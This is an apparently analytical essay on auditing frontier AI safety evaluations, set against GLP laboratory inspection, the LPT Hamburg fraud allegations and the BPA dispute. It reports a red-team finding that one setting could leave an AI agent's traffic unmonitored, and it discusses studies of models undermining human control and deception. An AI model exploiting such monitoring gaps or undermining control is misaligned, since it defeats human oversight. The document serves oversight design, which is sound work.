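The EU comes closest to having a monitoring authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act does not set up routine inspections like those GLP laboratories receive.

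Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to conduct model evaluations (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). It makes exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators run an additional test, so a developer could satisfy the requirement without anyone comparing the developer's own results with its logs.

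Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. A framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could reasonably ask for evaluation records as evidence that the company did what its framework describes. But a developer can follow its framework and still publish a wrong number, and the audit may or may not check for that.

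California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require publication and incident reports, but not an annual outside audit. California also requires developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Its law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This loosely resembles the EPA's signed compliance statement. A developer that knowingly misreported a bioweapons score could plausibly break the law, but the state would probably need a whistleblower to find out.

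The White House accord of September 2026 is broader and weaker. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may appoint auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

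The accord's commitments are voluntary and may not require an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company could apparently keep it by inviting a group to attack its models, without anyone examining the records behind its last report.

### How embedded assessments began

Outside evaluators used to test a nearly finished model over the internet, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company and can see how it uses and monitors its models.

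The first one was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which would then probably go unmonitored. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing this. When METR found another bug, which left some agents' calls unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than a day.

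METR and the research group Redwood then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues used both cases to work out how a permanent arrangement should work. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees doing similar work, including infrastructure, documents and staff, so that they can check what a manager tells them against the system. The evaluators would be there continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not merely embarrassing findings. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, in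 extreme cases, to a government.

The proposal concentrates on how developers use AI internally, so it covers agent monitoring, security controls and alignment. It would give evaluators access to evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs, which is most of what a study audit needs. But tracing published scores back to those logs is not one of the evaluators' main tasks under the proposal.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

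In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

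METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, soon provided the first test of the redaction terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster.

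That may well be true, since a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would be useful to its rivals. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers have to take much of the argument on trust, and outside assessment is supposed to reduce the need for that.

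Redactions would do less damage to a GLP-style audit. An auditor could report that it traced 30 published results to their logs and that 29 matched, which would reveal almost nothing about how the company builds its models. The auditor might have to redact the contents of a test, but could usually still disclose whether the numbers agreed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations' jobs and terms differ a good deal.

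Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can't publish information from its team's conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

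Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. The team will review some of the company's internal alignment evaluations and ask how well they detect deception and similar behavior. The team will see many transcripts from earlier runs, the models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal-only models.

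OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. A GLP quality assurance unit often has no similar way to take findings or disputes beyond management.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, though the work could still make the models safer.

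Critics objected that none of this amounted to employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

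OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. The reply is reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. But the pilot is narrower than Altman promised.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the company's seven principles. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but much less for a wrong number in a model report, because customers may rely on that number while the assessor waits.

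### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

Arrangements vary so much that readers need a way to tell a strong assessment from a weak one. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard for minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to document the terms under which it worked at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum's position on independence is that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

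Much useful work would not meet this standard. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Such disclosures are useful even when the conditions are poor, because readers would otherwise probably assume the conditions were better.

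In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mostly draw conclusions about one system. This level was the best existing practice in January 2026. The paper recommends AAL-2 as the near-term goal for leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the developer's statements and examine the company more broadly.

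At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues did not consider either level feasible yet. METR's access at Anthropic seems to be a step towards AAL-2, though a team can have AAL-2 access in one part of a company and see almost nothing elsewhere. GLP inspectors probably couldn't meet AAL-4 either, since a laboratory that forges its records consistently may deceive them for years.

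Two other proposals are closer to ordinary compliance work. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) suggests that outsiders check whether a developer has followed its own published framework. The American nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license **independent verification organizations**, private bodies that would check developers against government-set goals. Study audits would be optional for either kind of reviewer, so a review could confirm that a developer has every committee and policy in its framework without catching a wrong denominator in its reported results.

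### Who checks the original evaluation

The table separates people who examine the developer's own test from people who run a new one. A new test may show that the developer underestimated its model, but it can't establish that the developer reported its own test honestly, because two careful teams can get different scores from the same model.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Scope and access | Independence and publication | Original records or a fresh test? |
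| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA inspection, for comparison | Binding | Laboratory, records and specimens | The government chooses the inspector; FDA publishes warning letters | Original records |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code that supports a binding law | Evaluations of the model | The developer finds an independent evaluator | Fresh test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Compliance with the law's framework section | The developer hires an independent auditor every year | Records of compliance, perhaps including evaluations |
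| California and New York laws | Binding | Publication and incident reports | No annual outside audit | Neither |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the company's agreement | The company chooses an auditor or evaluator | Could be either |
| METR at Anthropic | Company commitment | Employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can redact | Could do both; its first report was about research speed |
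| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreement | Selected models, training data and test results | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say | Both |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreement | Selected alignment evaluations and past transcripts | Unpaid; no results on internal-only models | Reviews the tests and can run its own |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Agreement | The model, its reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI approved the published account | Fresh test |

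Transluce comes closest to a GLP study audit because it will have both the evaluations and many of their transcripts. But it is mainly asking about validity, or whether the tests capture the behavior that matters. It could answer that thoroughly without checking any percentages in a published report. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also focused on the argument and the evidence.

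Adding the missing check would take fairly little extra work once evaluators are inside the company. After each model report, an embedded team could pick a few results at random, ask for the protocol and all the runs, and recompute the figures. The developer shouldn't know in advance which results the team will pick. If the company had a working quality assurance unit, the team could also test the unit by reading its findings on the same evaluations and, if it passed, rely on it for the other results.

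An embedded team still couldn't punish anyone, and if METR's team left Anthropic, the company could keep training models. Some American resident inspectors have much more power. For example, a slaughterhouse can't legally process animals for human food without a federal inspector present.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks any authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under financial auditing standards, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

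The point about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic's October terms, announced a month after Gyges wrote, removed its veto over METR's reports but did not give METR power to compel anything. On social ties, Charnock and colleagues reply that excluding everyone with a past connection would be impractical because so few people have the right expertise. They prefer disclosure, staff rotation, and waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from working for a bank they supervised.

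Payment is only one threat to an evaluator's independence. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves its staff and controls its access. An unpaid evaluator may also want to be invited back. Laboratories in Britain pay fees for their GLP inspections, but this worries people less because a laboratory that dislikes its inspector can't hire another.

Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm like Accenture can easily meet these requirements. But Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, and a financial regulator would probably object to an auditor with that kind of business relationship with its client.

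There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which randomly selected factories were instead assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated by others. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed assignment, pay and repeat measurements together, it can't show which had the most effect. A developer's safety practices are also harder to measure twice than pollution.

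Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of paying auditors. They would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees financial audit firms. This body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That penalty would be similar to disqualification, but it would apply to the auditor rather than the team that ran a bad evaluation.

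Voluntary audits also expose the companies that agree to them to legal risk, because an evaluator's notes may end up in court. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that refuses audits has no such report to hand over. This is a strong argument for legally requiring audits of all the leading developers, especially if the law limits how litigants can use the auditor's working papers.

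Another objection is that there may be little to audit yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. An auditor who certified such a claim would mostly be making it look more credible.

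That is a serious problem for an audit of the claim "this model poses very low risk", but a much smaller one for "the model succeeded in 11 of 40 runs", which is specific enough to be shown false. Checking the second claim also takes less rare expertise. Software auditors, statisticians and people who have worked in GLP could learn to do it, and a larger pool of qualified people would make it practical for a regulator or a central fund to assign the auditor instead of letting the developer choose.

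## Alleged falsification at LPT Hamburg, a certified laboratory

An auditor who traces a published figure back to the raw data still depends on whoever recorded the data. In 2019, former employees of a German contract laboratory, the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT), alleged that its staff had replaced dead animals with living ones and rewritten results. LPT had about 175 employees at three sites, in Hamburg (its headquarters), Mienenbüttel in Lower Saxony, and Schleswig-Holstein. It was GLP-certified, and government inspectors had audited six of its studies weeks before the allegations became public. No authority has publicly confirmed that LPT falsified a study.

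### Animal welfare at Mienenbüttel

An activist from SOKO Tierschutz worked undercover at Mienenbüttel from December 2018 to March 2019. His footage appears to show monkeys restrained by their necks and dogs on floors smeared with blood, according to Williams's *German Lab Faces Criminal Charges After Undercover Investigation*. The television programme FAKT broadcast its first report on the case on 15 October 2019. The state agency that approves animal experiments filed a criminal complaint as soon as it learned of the footage, according to a government answer in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Verstöße gegen den Tierschutz im Tierversuchslabor Mienenbüttel und der Vorwurf der Fälschung* (2019). On 25 November police and veterinary officials searched all three sites.

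On 16 January 2020 the local district withdrew LPT's licence to keep laboratory animals at Mienenbüttel because it judged the company unreliable. The state government endorsed that judgment. LPT sued but later dropped the case, which a court closed on 5 November 2020, according to Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was passiert mit dem möglicherweise verseuchten LPT-Gelände in Mienenbüttel?* (2020).

Hamburg's health authority withdrew the permit for the main site in February 2020. It cited serious breaches of animal-welfare law and problems with documentation in a press release quoted in a petition update, *Second LPT Laboratory is forced to shut down!* (Carolin I, 2020). The site resumed work later that year after LPT appealed (Eurogroup for Animals, *The German LPT laboratories are allowed to resume animal testing*). The news site Totally Vegan Buzz, citing the broadcaster NDR, reported that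 LPT had appointed a new managing director and a new animal welfare officer before it resumed work. All three sites had closed by mid-2022, according to the campaign group Ärzte gegen Tierversuche.

These decisions mainly concerned how LPT treated its animals. A laboratory can mistreat a dog and still record its blood values honestly, so the closures are not evidence that the data were false, but they do give regulators a reason to examine the data more closely.

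### What former employees described

The undercover worker also reported that a monkey numbered 31m, in a drug study for a South Korean company, had a tattoo number that didn't match the number on its cage. Colleagues told him that the original 31m had died after six weeks and that staff had replaced it with a monkey about a year older. The study's records gave the original tattoo number throughout.

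After the October broadcast, former employees contacted FAKT, which aired their accounts on 5 and 26 November. Global 2000's *Gefährliches Vertrauen in die „Gute Laborpraxis“*, a February 2020 factsheet by an Austrian environmental group and two other campaign organisations, summarises them:

- A woman who had worked in Schleswig-Holstein said that rats died within days of the start of a short study, and that staff replaced them without recording the deaths.
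- A woman who had worked in Hamburg said that she had falsified documents on instructions. Somebody marked the values that did not fit, and she copied new ones onto a blank form with the old date and her signature. When she later refused, other staff did it.
- A former head of haematology, who left in 2005, said that a monkey given a high dose of a cancer drug had died and been replaced. At the end of the study, staff put the dead monkey's tattooed skin with the replacement's organs.
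- A former scientist said that tumours had become inflammations in study reports. He said he had told the responsible authority in 2005 and never heard back.

The accounts come from several people who worked at different sites. Two describe nearly the same trick with a monkey's tattoo, performed more than ten years apart, which makes both more credible. But the haematologist's account aired six weeks after the one about 31m, so he could have known about it. The undercover worker did not see the original monkey die; he relied on the tattoo and his colleagues' remarks. The state agency told FAKT that LPT had reported neither a death nor a replacement, which would be true whether LPT hid the swap or the swap never happened.

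### What inspectors and prosecutors established

The most detailed official account of the GLP inspections is another government answer, *Welche Studien zu Pestiziden wurden vom Tierversuchslabor LPT in Mienenbüttel durchgeführt?* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2020). Inspectors from several German states visited LPT in September 2019 and audited six studies, one of them chosen by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They found no relevant deviations, and their preliminary assessment was favourable. When the allegations surfaced, the inspectors reopened their assessment, began auditing more studies and asked LPT for further evidence.

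The September inspection was still open in March 2020. The Lower Saxony government said the final assessment would depend on the requested evidence and the criminal investigations.

Those investigations made little visible progress on the data. Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was wurde aus den Ermittlungen zu den Missständen im Tierversuchslabor Mienenbüttel?* (2021) reports that by October 2021, prosecutors in the town of Stade had passed the fraud case to Hamburg, where LPT had its headquarters, without concretely investigating it themselves. The Stade prosecutors were still pursuing two people over animal welfare. The only outside report they had commissioned was veterinary and took almost two years to arrive. Global 2000 also cites media reports that prosecutors in Kiel were investigating the replaced rats.

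Neither the final GLP assessment nor the outcome of the fraud inquiries appears to be public. The inspectors were waiting for prosecutors, and the Stade prosecutors were not examining the studies. After LPT closed its sites, the authorities may have had little reason to finish the work.

The public evidence supports a serious suspicion of fraud at LPT, but not a finding of fraud. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, nevertheless treated the matter as settled. It referred to "evidence of fraud" at LPT and asked the European Commission to discard all of the laboratory's studies.

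### The glyphosate studies

By then regulators had used LPT's work, including in the EU's 2017 decision to renew its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. Global 2000 attributed 21 of the 150 new GLP studies in the renewal application to LPT. Fourteen had "LPT" in their report numbers, and the group inferred from authors and dates that the other seven were also LPT's.

In *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) identified slightly more LPT studies, 24 among the more than 900 studies and publications considered in the European assessment. That is under 3 percent, but the total includes older studies and published research as well as the new GLP studies.

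BfR saw no reason to change its overall assessment. Most of the LPT studies had tested short-term effects or irritation of the skin and eyes. Three had tested for genetic mutations and found none. LPT had done none of the long-term studies that are the main basis for deciding whether a chemical causes cancer. So discarding every LPT study would leave nearly the same evidence on the most disputed question about glyphosate, whether it causes cancer.

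BfR's answer doesn't address the campaigners' broader argument. According to Global 2000, EU authorities automatically treated GLP studies as reliable and gave less weight to university research. Only one of 46 GLP studies on genetic damage reported any, while most of the 72 independent studies and tests did. Three of the 46 were LPT's, so that laboratory alone can't account for the contrast. But if GLP certification protects against fraud less well than the authorities assumed, they had less reason to discount the university research. How much less depends on how often certified laboratories falsify data, which one unproven case can't show.

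In March 2020 the Assessment Group on Glyphosate (2020), made up of four national authorities preparing the next renewal, promised to reject LPT's studies if fraud was proven or serious doubts arose about the laboratory's procedures. *Procedure and outcome of the draft Renewal Assessment Report on glyphosate* (Assessment Group on Glyphosate, 2021) states that the new application contained almost all of the earlier studies and that glyphosate met the criteria for approval. It does not mention LPT. The group apparently kept LPT's studies by default, as there was no final verdict on the laboratory. According to EFSA, the EU's current approval runs until 15 December 2033.

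### Why an audit could miss falsified records

German laboratories know when to expect inspectors. Inspections normally recur every three years, and a laboratory has to apply for them or lose its GLP status. BLAC's *Handbuch für GLP-Inspektionen* (2018), the German inspectors' manual, lists questioning the laboratory as the first step in preparing a visit. Staff therefore have time to put the archive in order, though inspectors can still surprise them with their choice of studies.

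More frequent visits might not have solved the problem. Global 2000 quotes an unnamed source who said that inspectors came to LPT two or three times a year. If that is right, the inspectors had many chances to notice any falsification.

If the employee in Hamburg described her work accurately, the false values were already in the raw data, under a plausible date and a genuine signature, and a study audit would have found that the report matched the raw data. The method she described required only a blank form and a pen, although BfR maintains that falsification under GLP is possible only with "high effort and criminal energy".

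Physical evidence would have been harder to fake. The undercover worker noticed the problem with 31m because he read the tattoo on the living animal. An inspector could have done the same during the study. Afterwards, a DNA test on the archived specimens could have shown whether the tattooed skin and the organs came from the same monkey. Another pathologist could also have re-examined the slides that supposedly showed inflammation.

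LPT's own quality assurance unit should have been better placed than any visitor to notice such things. But the employee in Hamburg said she had acted on instructions. If those instructions came from management, the unit would have had to report the falsification to the people who had ordered it and paid the unit's staff. None of the five accounts mentions the unit, so it is unclear what its members knew.

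The allegations became public because an activist filmed animals at Mienenbüttel and his footage prompted former employees to talk. One of them says he had warned the authority 14 years earlier. When FAKT asked about that warning, the authority replied that it had nothing on file because it kept records for only ten years, and that current staff knew of no such evidence from that period.

### What an AI developer could falsify

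There is no good public evidence that a leading AI developer has deliberately falsified a safety evaluation. The known errors, such as mislabelled figures and an open internet connection, look like accidents. But a developer could profit from a lower score on a dangerous-capability test, and each practice alleged at LPT has a fairly close equivalent in AI safety evaluation.

| Alleged at LPT | Equivalent in an AI evaluation | Check most likely to expose it |
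| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff replaced a dead monkey and kept its number | The team tests a weaker checkpoint and reports it as the released model | Reading the checkpoint's hash during a run; a rerun by outsiders |
| Staff left the deaths of rats out of the records | Someone deletes runs in which the model succeeded | Comparing the logs with separate records of computer use |
| An employee copied new values onto a form with the old date | Someone edits transcripts or scores after the run | A tamper-evident log |
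| Tumours became inflammations in the report | Someone relabels deception as an honest mistake | A second reading of the original transcripts |

A developer could also falsify part of the plan, for example by raising the threshold after seeing the score and backdating the protocol. A copy of the signed protocol held by an outsider would expose this.

### Tamper-evident logs

An ordinary log file is easy to change without leaving a trace. In a **tamper-evident log**, each entry includes a short code, or hash, computed from both the new record and the code before it:

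*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, such as the transcript of run 31, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code, and H is the function that computes the new code. If somebody later edits run 31, its code and the codes of all later runs change. An auditor who recomputes the codes can find the first one that doesn't match the stored version.

This does not protect against a developer that controls the whole log, because it can edit run 31 and recompute everything that follows. The developer therefore has to send the latest code to an outsider, perhaps every evening. In the simulated-network evaluation with 54 runs, the team could then still falsify a run on the day it took place, but not a week later when it saw that the total was over the threshold. The code reveals nothing useful about the transcript, so the outsider can hold it even if the transcript contains instructions for an attack.

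Like an ordinary audit trail, the log can't show whether the first entry was true. If the harness sends every prompt to the wrong checkpoint but records the right name, the chain will preserve the false name. It also omits runs that nobody logged. To find those, an auditor needs records from a different team, such as the one that manages the servers. The 54 runs had a combined limit of 5 billion tokens. Ten unlogged runs of 100 million tokens each could add up to another billion, which should stand out when the auditor compares the servers' count with the total in the transcripts. A determined team could charge the hidden runs to another project, so the auditor needs access to that project's account too.

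### Unannounced checks and outside reruns

Checking a running AI evaluation without notice is much easier than arriving unannounced at an animal laboratory. An auditor with permanent read-only access can pick a run from the master schedule, read the checkpoint's hash from the live system and compare it with the protocol before the evaluation team knows she is looking. The undercover worker did roughly the same when he read the monkey's tattoo. Someone who controls the servers could still show her a false hash, but that would take more planning and probably more accomplices than changing a name in a report.

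She needs access before the evaluation starts. A team that visits for six weeks on agreed dates, as Transluce did at OpenAI, can learn a great deal, but a dishonest developer could wait and falsify results after the team leaves. An inspector who logs in only occasionally may also miss a four-day evaluation entirely.

Outsiders can also repeat an AI evaluation. Repeating a 90-day rat study requires new rats and another three months, but a stored checkpoint doesn't change, and many evaluations take only days. After a credible allegation against an AI developer, a regulator or customer could ask for a rerun immediately instead of waiting years for a prosecutor. They would need the checkpoint whose hash the developer had deposited before the original test, because otherwise the developer could give them the same weaker substitute.

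A rerun exposes large falsifications better than small ones. Suppose a model's true success rate is 27.5 percent, or 11 in 40. About 95 percent of honest reruns would give between 6 and 16 successes. If the developer had used a weak checkpoint and reported no successes, a rerun would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the developer had instead changed two successes to failures and reported 9 in 40, just under the threshold of 10, and a rerun found 11, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the original transcripts could expose that change, so reruns can't replace the log.

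### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen someone change a result can tell an auditor which run to open, which is far more efficient than sampling runs. At LPT, several people apparently knew about the replaced monkey and joked about it at work. The scientist who says he went to the authority in 2005 did what a whistleblower is supposed to do, but it seems to have had no effect.

A reporting channel for AI evaluations should therefore lead to someone outside the management that ordered the test. Internally, this could be the board committee that oversees the quality assurance unit, but employees also need a recipient outside the company in case the board is part of the problem. The recipient should give a dated acknowledgement, keep the report for as long as the developer relies on the evaluation, and have access to the original logs. Confidentiality agreements should not prevent an employee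 from giving the recipient a run number or an unredacted transcript.

Anonymity will be hard to protect if only four people worked on a test. A false accusation could harm an honest evaluator, so the recipient should check the records before naming anyone. Tamper-evident logs can also help clear an evaluator who did nothing wrong.

Automation may gradually make whistleblowing less effective. Swapping a monkey and hiding the swap until the dissection requires many people who handle the animal to cooperate, or at least stay silent. When software launches the runs, grades the answers and drafts the report, one engineer with the right permissions might be able to change a result without any colleague noticing. Developers that automate their evaluations should require a second person to approve any change to a stored transcript or grade, so that at least one other employee knows about it.

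## When a correctly run test measures the wrong thing

The campaigners who attacked LPT's glyphosate studies also complained that regulators trusted GLP studies more than university research. Scientists had made the same complaint about another chemical more than ten years earlier. They argued that laboratories had followed GLP but used tests that could not detect the harm, an argument that did not depend on anyone having falsified data.

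### The bisphenol A dispute

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and food-can linings, and small amounts get into food. It imitates the hormone estrogen. The FDA and EFSA judged ordinary exposure safe, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) objected that the agencies had given much less weight to hundreds of academic studies reporting harm in animals at low doses.

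Their most telling criticism concerned the positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the experiment has failed, and finding no effect from the test substance means very little. In two of the GLP studies, a potent synthetic estrogen produced no effect. A third used a rat strain that responded only to over 100 times the dose of estrogen in a contraceptive pill. In a fourth, on mice, the positive control received at least 80 micrograms of the hormone estradiol per kilogram of body weight a day. Myers and colleagues estimated that BPA was about 1,000 times weaker in this kind of test, so they would not have expected the mice to react to the low doses people consume. They added that the study relied on methods from the 1950s, such as weighing organs, and did not test behavior.

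Tyl, who directed the third and fourth studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that she had chosen that estradiol dose because it produced the fullest range of effects, and that her earlier mouse work had found some effects at a tenth of it. She also argued that several of the academic studies had injected or implanted BPA, whereas people swallow it, and the gut and liver inactivate more than 95 percent of it before it reaches the general circulation.

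Tyl also pointed out that two larger studies had failed to reproduce a prominent academic finding of enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven mice. These were the same two studies whose positive controls had failed, so each side could cite them against the other. Regulators also had reasons to be cautious about academic studies. *Advancing human health risk assessment* lists problems that make them hard to combine with GLP studies, including low statistical power, uncertain chemical purity and selective reporting.

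Tyl's answer about the dose weakens the claim that her mice could hardly respond to estrogen. But she also credited GLP with assuring the validity of a study, which goes well beyond WHO's position that scientific design is not a goal of GLP. She argued that any serious harm would have shown up in the animals' organs, growth or fertility. This argument doesn't resolve the concern about behavior, which she agreed her studies were not designed to investigate.

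### What CLARITY-BPA found

American agencies tried to bring the two sides together through the CLARITY-BPA programme, which began in 2012. An FDA laboratory ran a two-year GLP study on rats, dosing the young animals directly by mouth and checking their housing for stray BPA. It also sent tissues to 14 university laboratories without revealing which doses the animals had received. This let the academics apply their own methods to rats kept under the same conditions.

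*A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* reports that the FDA laboratory found no BPA-related health effects except possibly at the highest dose, while one of the university studies suggested a higher risk of prostate cancer in old age. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* gives a very different reading, in which the lowest dose affected the brain, heart, prostate and other organs in both parts of the programme.

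Regulators still disagree. In its 2023 *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA considered the CLARITY data along with other research and cut its tolerable daily intake 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* reports that agencies in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk in ordinary diets, which they estimate contain less than 500 nanograms per kilogram. CLARITY removed most of the doubt about how the animals had been kept and dosed, but experts still could not agree on which changes in the animals counted as harm.

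### How laboratories get validated methods

GLP laboratories can usually follow the OECD's test guidelines instead of inventing their own tests. These guidelines are separate from GLP and specify details such as the number of animals and what to measure. Tyl describes how a new method becomes official. One laboratory works out the details, then government, industry and contract laboratories try the method on known chemicals, some identified only by code. Officials publish the results and a draft guideline for comment and peer review. For one hormone test, 17 laboratories took part.

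This process partly settles whether the test is valid before a study begins. The quality assurance unit can then check that the laboratory followed the method. But the process is slow. In 1996 the US Congress ordered new tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 2000, and Myers and colleagues were still waiting for them in 2008.

AI evaluators have few methods with this kind of support. Guidance from NIST and the International Network does not establish that a particular score predicts real harm. A comparable trial might give several teams a set of models under code names, some trained to have a dangerous skill, and test whether the teams could identify which ones had been trained that way. The trial would be worth running, even though a method that works on this year's models might fail on next year's.

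### SWE-bench Verified

The AI test SWE-bench Verified had seemed unusually well checked. It asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program tests each fix. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI published a final set of 500 in 2024. Developers then widely quoted the scores when they released models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so the test would reject many correct fixes.

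That percentage comes to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full set. A model with no inside knowledge therefore might not score much above 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent.

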